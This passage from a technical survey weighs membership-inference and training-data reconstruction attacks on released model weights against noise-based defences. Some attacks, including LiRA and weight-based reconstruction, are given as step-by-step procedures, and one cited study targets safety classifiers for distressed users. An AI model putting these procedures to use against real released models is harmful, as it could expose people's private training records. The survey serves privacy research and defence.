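Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested simpler noise on models that flag dangerous conversations or users in distress. Their attack targets conversations that are hard for a separate model to classify, since unusual confidence about those is a sign of memorisation. Against a classifier for users who may need emotional support, it identified 19% of the flagged training conversations at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding Laplace noise to the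 raw scores made the attack less effective. For one small model, noise with a scale of 0.5 reduced the attack's AUC from 0.87 to 0.70. At scales up to 0.1, the AUC fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and accuracy by less than one.

These methods can be useful for a model on a company's server, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the noise out. In Hughes and colleagues' example, the attack's AUC would go back to 0.87. Even if the developer publishes the weights with code that adds the noise, the downloader can delete that code.

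Even on a server, an attacker who can repeat a query could average this kind of noise away. Forough and Haddadi accept this, so they assume that the company prevents or limits repeated queries. The average of 100 answers with Laplace noise of scale 0.5 has about the same spread as a single answer with noise of scale 0.05. DynaNoise also doesn't protect against attacks that use only the predicted label, and it has no formal guarantee.

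Defences that change the training do survive publication, because their effects are in the weights and a downloader can't simply switch them off. Forough and Haddadi also tested SELENA, which trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model to imitate their predictions on each record, using only the models that weren't trained on that record. On CIFAR-10, this reduced LiRA's success from 61% to 52% and the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 77%. SELENA has no formal guarantee either.

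## Whether having the weights helps an attacker detect membership

Someone who downloads a model can run every attack that works on its outputs, but researchers disagree about whether having the weights also makes membership easier to detect. Tests that use only outputs measure the full membership risk of a release if the weights don't help, but may miss leaks if they do. Both the sceptics and the supporters of light noise rely heavily on these tests.

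### The strongest attack on outputs

LiRA, short for Likelihood Ratio Attack, is still the main benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). Carlini and colleagues designed it to fix a weakness of the simple loss attack. A low loss may mean that the model trained on a record, or only that the record is easy. LiRA therefore measures how hard each record is:

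1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half don't.
2. Note each model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but φ roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
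4. Compute φ for the target model, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio points to membership.

For an unusual photograph of a truck, φ might average 1 (73% confidence) in models trained without it and 4 (98%) in models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model is 97% confident, φ is about 3.5, which is about 19 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set as if it was not. For an ordinary photograph, φ might average 5 without it and 5.5 with it, with the same standard deviation. If the target model is 99.5% confident, the ratio is only 1.02, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The simple loss attack would wrongly rate the ordinary photograph as the more likely member, because the model is more confident about it.

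With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The simple loss attack found none on either. LiRA worked just as well when the reference models' data came from the same source but didn't overlap with the target's. Using the wrong network design made LiRA only slightly less effective, in one case reducing the share of members found from 5% to 4%. Each reference model took about six minutes to train, and using more than 64 helped little. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that a newer attack, RMIA, gets similar results with fewer reference models.

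The best test would compare how likely training is to produce the published weights with and without the record in the training data. Nobody can calculate that for a neural network, so LiRA instead uses a single number, the model's confidence on the record. Researchers disagree about how much evidence is lost by doing this.

### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that it throws away nothing, given one assumption about training. They assume that the probability of ending with weights θ is proportional to

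$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\text{total training loss at } \theta}{T}\Big)$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution, which comes from physics. T is the temperature, and a higher T means more random training.

Now hold the other training records fixed, and let p(θ) be the probability density of the weights without record z. Adding z multiplies this density by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ is the loss on z, and then rescales it so that the total probability is still 1. When the attacker divides the density with z by the density without it, p(θ) cancels:

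$$\frac{p(\theta\mid z\text{ in})}{p(\theta\mid z\text{ out})} = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}}{\int e^{-\ell(t,z)/T}\,p(t)\,dt} = \exp\Big(\frac{\tau(z)-\ell(\theta,z)}{T}\Big)$$

Here τ(z) is roughly the typical loss on z among models trained without z, which an attacker can estimate with reference models. The published weights affect the membership prediction only through their loss on z, which a black-box attacker can also see.

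More randomness in training (a higher T) hides membership better. For example, if a record's typical loss is 0.5 and the released model's loss on it is 0.2, the ratio is about 20 at T = 0.1 but only 1.35 at T = 1.

Jebreel and colleagues later cited this result about the importance of the loss as a reason to focus on black-box attacks, as did Jebreel and Sánchez.

Sablayrolles and colleagues also built an attack that does use the weights, for logistic regression. It subtracts the weights of a second model, trained on other data, and checks whether the difference points in the direction that training on the record would have moved the weights. With 400 images, it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for an attack that used one loss threshold for every record. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a separate threshold for each record. The method fails for neural networks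 because two networks can behave identically with their internal units in a different order, which makes subtracting their weights meaningless.

### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

Suri and colleagues argue that ordinary stochastic gradient descent doesn't produce a Boltzmann distribution. A method called Langevin dynamics produces one by adding Gaussian noise to every step while shrinking the steps towards zero. Ordinary training takes larger steps, and its randomness comes from which records are in each batch.

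Late in training, the weights jitter around a minimum of the loss. Suppose the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another. Under a Boltzmann distribution, the possible weights form a cloud that is ten times as wide in the flatter direction. In ordinary training, batch randomness is stronger in the steeper direction, which makes the cloud roughly round. The probability of the weights then depends mainly on their distance from the minimum, and two sets of weights with the same loss can be at very different distances. If a record moves the minimum in the flatter direction, an attacker might be able to detect the shift in the round cloud even when it would be too small to detect in the elongated one.

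To take advantage of this, an attacker needs to know how far a record would move the minimum, and in which direction. That depends on the record's gradient and on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Let n be the number of training records, L₀ the average loss on the others, and

$$v = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\theta,z), \qquad u = H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)$$

Including z moves the minimum by about −v/n, and u is the distance and direction from the minimum without z to the published weights. With η for the learning rate and β for the momentum (the share of each step that carries over into the next), the membership score is approximately

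$$\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{1+\beta} - \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(2\,u\cdot v + \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{n}\Big)$$

The score rises when the published weights are closer to the minimum with z than to the minimum without it, because the part in large brackets is then negative. Two further terms are negligible when the penalty on large weights is small. Surprisingly, a high loss also raises the score. Suri and colleagues argue, without a rigorous proof, that the bracketed part outweighs this effect, so low loss still points to membership overall.

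### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned the formula into an attack that needs no reference models:

1. At the published weights, compute the Hessian and the average gradient of the known training records.
2. Add a small constant, usually 0.2, to each of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in its main directions. Some are close to zero or slightly negative, so inverting the matrix without this correction would be unreliable.
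3. Compute the candidate's loss and gradient, and leave the candidate out of the average gradient.
4. Multiply both gradients by the inverse Hessian to get u and v.
5. Calculate the score and compare it with a threshold.

Intuitively, this works because the gradients of all the training records sum to nearly zero at the end of training. If the known records' gradients leave a remainder that the candidate's gradient would cancel, the candidate was probably in the training set.

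The attacker therefore has to know every other training record, as well as the learning rate, momentum and weight penalty. The theory also assumes that training has settled near a minimum and that removing one record leaves the curvature there unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold for records that aren't outliers, but the people whose records are outliers are usually most at risk.

Computing power is another obstacle. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so it has about 500 million entries for a network with 22,500 weights and a billion billion for one with a billion weights. Computing the Hessian for the smaller network took 43 minutes, compared with 192 minutes to train LiRA's reference models. An approximation that never stores the Hessian worked almost as well but took 85 seconds per record, or nearly a day for 1,000 records.

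The table gives each attack's AUC, followed by the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA used 127 reference models.

| Task and model | Loss attack | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, two-layer network | 0.531, 0% | 0.644, 0.98% | 0.703, 7.52% |
| Clothing photographs, two-layer network | 0.507, 0.10% | 0.578, 0.63% | 0.594, 0.89% |
| Odd or even digits, logistic regression | 0.500, 0.09% | 0.568, 0.63% | 0.542, 0.51% |
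| Fewer shopping records, four-layer network | 0.666, 0% | 0.843, 9.09% | 0.691, 0.16% |

The attack did far better than LiRA on the first task, but LiRA did better on the digits, where the theory's assumption about the shape of the loss should be most accurate. On the four-layer network, raising the constant in step 2 from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the share of members found from 0.16% to 12.12%. A real attacker would need a way to choose that constant without already knowing which examples are members.

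The value of the weights is also hard to separate from the value of knowing the other records, which LiRA doesn't require. To test this, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to a black-box attack that trained 100 reference models for each candidate. Its AUC was 0.737, against 0.791 for their own attack, and they conclude that most of the advantage comes from the weights. But a version of LiRA with this knowledge scored only 0.633, compared with 0.767 for ordinary LiRA. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so these black-box attacks probably used it poorly, and a better one might close the gap.

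The attack also gets much weaker if the attacker is missing some records. With a smaller set of shopping records and a two-layer network, it found 19% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the attacker knew all the other training records. That dropped to 4.2% when the attacker knew 90% of them and 1.6% at 80%. LiRA found 2.8% when the attacker knew none of them. The unknown records also have gradients, which obscure the gradient of the record the attacker is looking for. The danger is most realistic when a developer adds a few private records to a large public dataset.

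The two attacks often find different members. In a sample of 500 members and 500 non-members, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of about 5%, LiRA found 110 members and the Inverse Hessian Attack found 115. The published agreement rates imply that both attacks flagged the same 42 members and no non-members. An auditor who used only LiRA would therefore have missed 73 members that the Inverse Hessian Attack found using the weights. With only 500 non-members in the sample, the true false-positive rate when both attacks must agree could be around 0.6%.

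### Attacks that don't need the other training records

Carlini and colleagues tested whether adding a white-box signal, the length of the gradient on the candidate record, would improve LiRA. Adding it raised the AUC but made no difference at low false-positive rates. This is good evidence against that particular signal, but gradient length tends to rise and fall with the loss, and it leaves out the gradient's direction, which the Inverse Hessian Attack depends on.

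Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, looked for unusual ways a model uses features. One of their face-recognition models had trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The model relied on the background for this photograph, though it relied on his face for others. A model that treats pink as a sign of Blair probably learned this from a particular photograph, even if its outputs look normal.

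For a linear model, their attack trains a similar model on other data and subtracts its weights from the target's. It treats features that the target relies on unusually heavily as evidence of membership. For a deep network, the attack approximates the rest of the network as linear at each layer and combines the evidence from all layers. The attacker needs data from the same source as the training data, but no training records.

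On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a black-box attack in the style of Shokri and colleagues. On handwritten digits, where the model was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, one version of the attack was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the black-box attack. On the Adult census records, the black-box attack was slightly better.

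However, this black-box attack was weak. When Carlini and colleagues tested a similar one on CIFAR-10, it found 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 8.4%. With a stricter threshold, Leino and Fredrikson could be right about at least 75% of the candidates they identified as members on every image model, but half of all their candidates were members. If only one in ten had been, an accuracy of 75% on those identifications would have fallen to about 25%.

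Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, try to provoke a stronger signal. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it activates the network's internal layers in much the same way as the candidate photograph. They then give this artificial image to GLiR, a detector by Leemann and colleagues that compares gradients with those expected from members and non-members. These are the results on CIFAR-10, again as AUC followed by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

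| Network | GLiR alone | GLiR with LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 | 0.534, 0.06% | 0.811, 2.39% |
| AlexNet | 0.578, 0.11% | 0.885, 3.05% |
| DenseNet | 0.557, 0.15% | 0.546, 0.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.584, 0.13% | 0.530, 0.08% |

The improvement is large for ViT-4, a small transformer, and AlexNet, an older and shallower design, but small or absent for the two deeper networks. Kravchik Taub and colleagues also tuned the attack for each network on 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, which most attackers wouldn't have. They compared it only with other white-box attacks, so the experiment shows that attackers can make better use of the weights, but not that this attack beats LiRA.

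Nobody has yet shown that a typical downloader, who knows few of the training records, gains much over LiRA by using the weights. The argument for a large gain relies on small models and on attackers who know almost all the other training records.

### What this means for noise

If Langevin dynamics leads to a Boltzmann distribution, a developer could add suitably scaled noise during training to bring the model closer to the case where having the weights gives an attacker no advantage over knowing the loss. The attacker could still detect membership from the loss. In the earlier example with T = 0.1, the loss alone multiplied the odds of membership by about 20.

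To hide membership as well, the noise has to make T large enough. If no record's loss can exceed B, the formula implies that the ratio lies between e^(−B/T) and e^(B/T), so ε is at most B/T. With B = 2, the theorem applies equally well to a model with a temperature of 0.1, where this bound is a useless 20, and to one with a temperature of 2, where it is 1.

DP-SGD also adds noise equally in all directions, but it clips gradients and usually doesn't shrink its steps towards zero, so the theorem may not apply to it. Its guarantee already assumes that the attacker has the weights, so a small ε protects the model whether or not white-box attacks are stronger. Whether they are stronger matters more when ε is too large to guarantee much. Carlini and colleagues found that clipping and very little noise reduced LiRA to chance. With a clipping length of 5, a noise multiplier of 0.2 lowered the model's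 accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.1%. But LiRA uses only the model's outputs, and they didn't report a white-box attack on these models.

Leino and Fredrikson tested their white-box attack against DP-SGD. On three of their nine datasets, the attack worked about as well with noise at ε = 16 as without it. On two of these, it was correct only about 52% of the time even without noise, so there was little for the noise to prevent. The third result, from a face-recognition model trained on 285 photographs, is more worrying. The attack had been correct about 62% of the time, and noise that cut the model's accuracy from 84% to 46% barely weakened the attack. This is a reason to test light noise against attacks that use the weights, though one very small dataset isn't enough to reject light noise.

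### A fairer comparison

A decisive experiment would compare two attackers who differ only in whether they have the weights. Both would have the same reference models and know the same training records. One would run LiRA. The other would also compute a score from the gradient's direction for the target and every reference model, and fit LiRA's normal distributions jointly to this score and the model's confidence. Any improvement would come from the weights.

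The target should be a large, well-regularized network, since that is what a careful developer would release. With 100,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still give about 100 false positives, enough for a reasonably precise measurement. The researchers should repeat the test with different amounts of noise, and with attackers who know none, half or nearly all of the other records. If the weights helped only attackers who know nearly all of the other records, output-based tests would be good enough for most releases.

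The main difficulty is computation time. At 85 seconds per record, scoring 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members on 64 reference models would take one machine about 34 years, even for a network with only 22,500 weights. Researchers would first need a much faster way to approximate the inverse Hessian.

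## Whether training examples can be rebuilt from a classifier's weights

Reconstruction is harder than testing for membership, because the attacker has no record to start from. A classifier also gives only labels and scores, whereas a language model may output its training text when prompted. An older approach adjusts an image until the classifier is as confident as possible that the image belongs to a chosen class, but this usually produces a blurry average of the class. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues were the first to rebuild many individual training images from the weights of a neural network classifier, in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022).

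### The equation that training leaves behind

Suppose a classifier separates animals from vehicles, and its output Φ is positive for one class and negative for the other. If y is the correct label, written as +1 or −1, then yΦ is positive when the model is right and grows as the example gets further from the decision boundary. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−yΦ)), never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after the model gets every example right. By then the examples nearest the boundary dominate the weight updates, because the loss is about 150 times as sensitive to the output at yΦ = 5 as at yΦ = 10.

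If training continues long enough, the weights end up pointing in the same direction as a weighted sum over these nearest examples. Up to an overall scale,

$$\theta = \lambda_1 y_1\,G(x_1) + \lambda_2 y_2\,G(x_2) + \dots + \lambda_n y_n\,G(x_n)$$

Here G(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output on example xᵢ, which measures how the output changes as each weight increases. Each coefficient λᵢ is at least zero, and it can be positive only for the examples closest to the boundary, whose distance from it is called the margin. The equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for a network that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. The proof assumes infinitesimally small training steps and a network in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Many simple networks have this property if they use ReLU units, which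 pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero.

The sum mixes many examples, but the network stores many different mixtures. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of only the examples that unit responds to. If one unit responds to photographs A and B and a second responds only to A, then rescaling the second unit's weights and subtracting them from the first's leaves a multiple of B. The attacker doesn't know which units respond to which photographs, so they have to solve for the photographs and the pattern of responses at the same time.

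There is one equation for each weight. A network that takes 32 × 32 colour images has 3,072 inputs. With two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, it has about 4.1 million weights. If the training set contains 500 images, the unknowns are 500 × 3,072 pixel values and 500 coefficients, or about 1.5 million. Because there are more equations than unknowns, Haim and colleagues expected the weights to contain enough information to recover the images. By the same count, this network's weights could determine at most about 1,300 images on the margin. Recovering all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would involve 154 million unknowns, far more than the number of equations.

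### Searching for the images

The attack treats the published weights as fixed and searches for training data that would explain them:

1. Create m candidate images of random noise, with m at least twice the number of training images. A rough upper limit on that number is enough. Label half the candidates +1 and half −1.
2. Give each candidate a random coefficient λ between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate the loss below, which measures how badly the candidates fail to explain the weights.
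4. Adjust every pixel and coefficient slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat 100,000 times.

$$L = \Big\lVert \theta - \big(\lambda_1 y_1\,G(x_1) + \dots + \lambda_m y_m\,G(x_m)\big)\Big\rVert^2 + 5\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,-\lambda_i) + L_{\text{prior}}$$

The middle term penalises negative coefficients. The last term encodes what the attacker already knows about the data, which in these experiments was only that pixel values lie between −1 and 1.

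Haim and colleagues first tried this on 20 points on a circle and recovered all 20. They then trained one network on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs to separate animals from vehicles and another on 500 handwritten digits to separate odd from even. The networks were 77.6% and 88.0% accurate on new images, respectively. The attack recovered dozens of the training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. The good reconstructions were of images at the margin, as the theory predicts.

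The researchers did 100 runs with different settings, each taking about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, or about two days in total. The runs produced 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. To pick out the good ones, they compared all the candidates with the real training images and averaged the closest matches to each. An attacker can't do this without having the training images. They might look for images that reappear in different runs, but Domingo-Ferrer's objection still partly applies, since they have no sure way to tell a real training image from a plausible false one.

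The training was also unusual, with a million passes through a very small dataset, every image used at every step, and tiny starting weights in the first layer. Reconstructions were about as good after only 10,000 passes, and the attack also worked on a network trained in batches of 50. But reconstructions were clearly worse with ordinary starting weights, even for networks trained on only 10 or 50 images.

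### More classes and weight decay

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues removed some of these restrictions in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023). For a classifier with many classes, they replaced the single output in the equation with the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. They counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training image was above 0.4. This threshold is much more lenient than the 80% that Ziller and colleagues required for medical scans, but two images that meet it usually look alike to a person.

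With 500 CIFAR-10 training images, many more could be reconstructed from a ten-class network than from a two-class one, probably because more classes put more examples at the margin. The ten-class network was only 32% accurate on new images, so nobody would release it.

Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, made the attack work on networks with ordinary starting weights. At some settings it exposed more images than the tiny starting weights had, again by pushing more examples to the margin, and it barely changed the error on new images. This weakens the case for using regularization instead of noise. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had found that dropout and weight penalties together made membership attacks much less successful, but a weight penalty can evidently help an attacker reconstruct images.

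The largest experiment used 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 and a network with 10,000 units in each hidden layer. Most of the images were at or near the margin, but only a few dozen reconstructions, roughly 1% of the training set, passed the 0.4 threshold. The network had about 130 million weights for about 15 million unknowns, so a shortage of equations doesn't explain the poor result. Buzaglo and colleagues leave convolutional networks, text and tables to future work.

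### False solutions

An attacker who solves the equation still can't identify the training data if many different datasets solve it. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker who knows nothing about the data in advance faces infinitely many false solutions.

The main construction replaces a training image x, which has coefficient λ, with two images, x + v and x − v, each with coefficient λ/2. If both new images activate exactly the same hidden units as x, together they contribute exactly what x did, so the equation still holds without x. Two images with the same label that activate the same units can also be merged into one image somewhere between them.

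The direction of v determines how far apart the two halves can be. Five hundred photographs span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions in which a small colour image can vary. The first-layer weights are sums of training images, so changes in the other directions don't affect any hidden unit. The attacker can therefore move the two halves any distance apart in those directions without violating the equation. So having 4.1 million equations for 1.5 million unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, especially since the attacker searches with more candidates than there are images.

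Refael and colleagues also tested this on artificial data and on CIFAR photographs. When the attacker knew less about the range of the data, the search began further from that range, and the results were further from the real training images. This helps explain why Haim and colleagues succeeded, since they knew the range of the pixels and usually began with faint noise near the middle of it.

This is weak protection for photographs, because the range of pixel values is common knowledge. The attacker can also rule out the most distant false solutions by searching only among combinations of the first-layer weights, which reveal the directions that the training data occupies. False solutions within those directions remain, but they must activate the same units, which limits how far a split can go.

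Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes networks harder to attack, whereas Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer. The difference may come from what each attacker knew in advance, but given these conflicting results, a developer can't count on longer training as a defence.

Symmetry creates another kind of false solution. Some networks are designed to give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. When Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked such networks in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, the search tended to drift towards the average of an image and its reflection. They got better results on handwritten digits by using a second neural network to generate the candidate images, because networks used this way tend to produce smooth, natural-looking shapes. For 50 digits, the average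 dissimilarity from the real images fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

### When the solution is unique

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, asked when the equation has only one solution. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their input to a power α, which is easier to analyse than ReLU:

- With α = 1, the weights determine only the sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over all the examples, so no one can separate the examples.
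- With α = 2, they determine only the sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, a table of how features vary together. Many different datasets have the same table.
- With α = 3 or more, they determine every example at the margin, provided that the network is wide enough and the examples are linearly independent and of length 1.

For inputs with d features and α = 3, a "wide enough" network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden units. That is about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 photograph, while 1,000 units are enough for at most 44 features. A small table of patient records is therefore closer to meeting the condition than a set of photographs. The weights must also point in every direction of the input space, which is impossible when the training data leaves some directions unused. Refael and colleagues' false solutions can be arbitrarily far from the truth in exactly this case, so the two results are compatible.

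Even a unique solution can be hard to find, because the search can get stuck. Shen and colleagues found that splitting candidates helps with this too. When progress stalls, their method checks whether moving two copies of a candidate in opposite directions would lower the loss. If so, it replaces the candidate with the two copies, each with half the original coefficient. They added this step to an existing attack on networks trained on 100 images. For both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, splitting improved 21 of 25 images chosen from those that came out reasonably well with or without it. On CIFAR-10, images that the original attack had reconstructed badly hardly changed.

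An attacker who also knows the weights from before training can work with the change in the weights instead. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* that this is enough to recover every training example approximately, if the network is wide enough and only its last layer is trained. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed infinite width, but the required width is still enormous. For 100 photographs that contribute equally to the sum, the formula for the width gives more than 10¹⁵ hidden units when its unspecified constants are set to 1.

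Tansley and colleagues got much better results in their experiments than that guarantee suggests. They used the change in the first layer's weights to find the directions that the data occupies, then searched only in those directions. On artificial data with 60 features that varied in only 30 directions, this halved the network width needed for a good reconstruction. They also recovered CIFAR-10 images reasonably well from five-layer networks, though the training sets had only 10 or 100 images. Knowing the initial weights is a realistic assumption when a developer fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download the original.

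### An attacker who knows every record but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave the attacker much more information. The attacker knows the weights, the training procedure and every training record except one, and tries to rebuild the missing record. Differential privacy assumes a similar attacker.

For logistic regression the attack is exact and takes a few lines of algebra. Like the Inverse Hessian Attack, it relies on the gradients of all the records adding up to zero at the end of training (a weight penalty only adds a known term). The attacker adds up the gradients of the known records and reverses the sign to get the missing record's gradient. That gradient equals (p − y)x, where x is the record's features, p is the model's predicted probability and y is the true label, 0 or 1. These models normally include a constant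 feature equal to 1, so the gradient's entry for that feature is p − y. If that entry is −0.2 and the entry for age is −7.4, the missing person's age is −7.4 / −0.2 = 37, and the label is 1 because p − y is negative. The attack works just as well on a model that hasn't overfitted.

Neural networks don't allow this shortcut, so Balle and colleagues trained another neural network to do the reconstruction:

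1. Collect other records of the same kind as the missing one.
2. For each of them, train a reference model on the known records plus that one.
3. Train a reconstruction network that takes a model's weights as input and outputs the extra record.
4. Give it the published weights.

They tested this on 1,000 models for each of two datasets, each model with a different missing image. They compared the reconstruction's average squared error per pixel with that of the most similar image the attacker already had. If the reconstruction's error was lower, the attacker had learned something specific about the missing image from the model.

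| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using the model's outputs only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack on models with ReLU units | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The standard attack clearly worked, and the models weren't badly overfitted. Accuracy on training data exceeded accuracy on new data by less than one percentage point for the digits and by about five points for CIFAR-10. Adding more known records didn't help hide the missing one, and the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0039 with 50,000 other photographs in the training set. Having the weights helped only a little on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 the attack that used only the model's outputs had four times the error.

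The attack failed when the starting weights were random. Balle and colleagues trained five million reference models on digits, 500 for each extra image, to compensate, but this didn't help. Unknown random batches also made the attack harder, especially at high learning rates. As with Tansley and colleagues' method, developers are most exposed when they start from public weights, especially if most of their training data is public too.

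The computation required also limits the attack. The CIFAR-10 models had about 55,000 weights and were only around 40% accurate, yet the reconstruction network needed 226 million weights. Producing reconstructions closer to the original than the most similar known image took about 8,000 reference models for the digits and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Two versions of one model

An attacker can rebuild a person's training record without having the other records if the developer publishes the model both before and after deleting that record. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking a developer to delete a record may therefore expose it.

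The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Let β⁺ be the weights with the person's record x in the training data and β⁻ the weights after complete retraining without it. Then

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = a\,x$$

where a is a single number and C is a table of how the features vary together in the training data, plus a term for any weight penalty. The attacker estimates C from public data of the same kind, multiplies it by the difference between the two sets of weights, and gets the deleted record up to scale. The constant feature, which must equal 1, then fixes the scale.

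Bertran and colleagues extended this to other losses, for which the difference in the weights approximately reveals the deleted record's gradient. They also attacked models that convert an image to a fixed list of features and train only a final layer on it. The attacker recovers the feature list, then searches for an image that produces it. On handwritten digits, clothing photographs and CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were closer to the deleted ones than an average public image or the public image whose prediction changed most.

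Simple models would normally seem safe. On a linear model that predicts income from census data, a membership attack did little better than guessing. But publishing a second version of such a model can reveal a whole training record, even when the first version had no detectable membership leak. Released weights are especially vulnerable because people can keep the old version.

Deleting several people's records at once would protect them somewhat. In linear regression, the attacker would then get a weighted sum of the deleted records and would have to separate them. This gives no guarantee, but calibrated noise does. In the earlier example of logistic regression with 10,000 records, changing one record moves the whole weight vector by at most 0.02, and the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.19. If the developer draws fresh noise for each release, the noise in the difference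 between the two versions has a standard deviation of about 0.27 in every weight, which hides the deleted record. The second release doesn't use that record, so it doesn't weaken that person's guarantee. It does weaken the guarantee for everyone who stays in the data, because both releases use their records.

### Turning a membership test into reconstruction

An attacker who can reconstruct records can also test for membership. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves a partial converse. The attacker in the proof designs the distribution the training data comes from and may tailor it to the training algorithm.

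For a training set of n records, the attacker draws up a list of n²/δ candidates, where δ is a small probability of failure. The training records are a random sample from this list. The attacker applies a membership test to every candidate and keeps those that pass. If the test's false-positive rate is around δ²/n² or lower, the candidates kept are probably all real training records. The fraction of the training set recovered is about equal to the test's true-positive rate.

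With 1,000 training records and δ = 1%, the list has 100 million candidates, and the test must misclassify no more than about one in ten billion non-members as members. Measured attacks fall far short of this. On CIFAR-10, LiRA finds 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A test with those error rates, applied to this list, would return about 84 real records and 100,000 false ones.

Domingo-Ferrer pointed out that an attacker can't test every candidate if the number of possible records is astronomical. Levi and Dagan show that this isn't always necessary, by constructing data that falls into a manageable number of categories, each containing a vast number of possible records. For each category, the attacker works out the one likely record directly from the weights and tests only that.

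They use this construction to prove a limit for a class of convex learning problems. If an algorithm is accurate on every distribution and trains on about as many records as it would need without any privacy protection, then there is some distribution for which an attacker can efficiently reconstruct a constant fraction of its training set. Better design cannot prevent this under those conditions, which supports the strict view that accuracy and privacy conflict.

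The theorem doesn't apply to any particular released model, though. Its distribution is artificial, and the number of features it requires grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of records. Ignoring constants, 100 records would need more than 10¹⁶ features.

### Which attacks researchers have tested against noise

Of these attacks, the one by Balle and colleagues was tested directly against noise. They trained digit classifiers with DP-SGD, using all the data at every step, a clipping length of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Reconstruction failed even at large values of ε, where the noise hardly reduced accuracy, and results were similar on CIFAR-10. With stronger noise, the reconstruction network produced realistic but wrong digits, so an attacker might not notice the failure.

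This is only weak evidence that light noise is enough, because an attack that fails when it doesn't know the starting weights was likely to fail against noise too. The e^ε limit on rebuilding a record, which Balle and colleagues prove for close copies too, is better evidence. If the best blind guess at a detailed photograph has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of coming close enough, an ε of 60 (with δ = 0) still keeps the attacker's chance below one in 10,000, although it doesn't guarantee that the attacker can't tell whether the photograph was in the training data. The protection against rebuilding disappears if the attacker has a shortlist of a few candidates.

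The margin-based attacks have not been tested in a comparable way. Haim and colleagues mention differential privacy only as a possible defence that would greatly reduce accuracy. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that future work could try to protect examples at the margin specifically. Shen and colleagues and Tansley and colleagues also attacked networks trained without noise, as did Bertran and colleagues in their experiments on deleted images. Ziller and colleagues' results with very light noise don't provide such a test, because their attacker used gradients from training.

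DP-SGD would plausibly disrupt a margin-based attack. Clipping changes how much each example contributes, and the noise adds a random term to the weights that does not come from the training images. A network trained this way would also rarely reach the near-zero loss the equation depends on. But an attacker could adapt the equation to allow for clipping and noise, so a fair test would need to use an attack designed for DP-SGD. It would also need to increase the noise gradually from almost none, on networks where the attack is known to work without noise.

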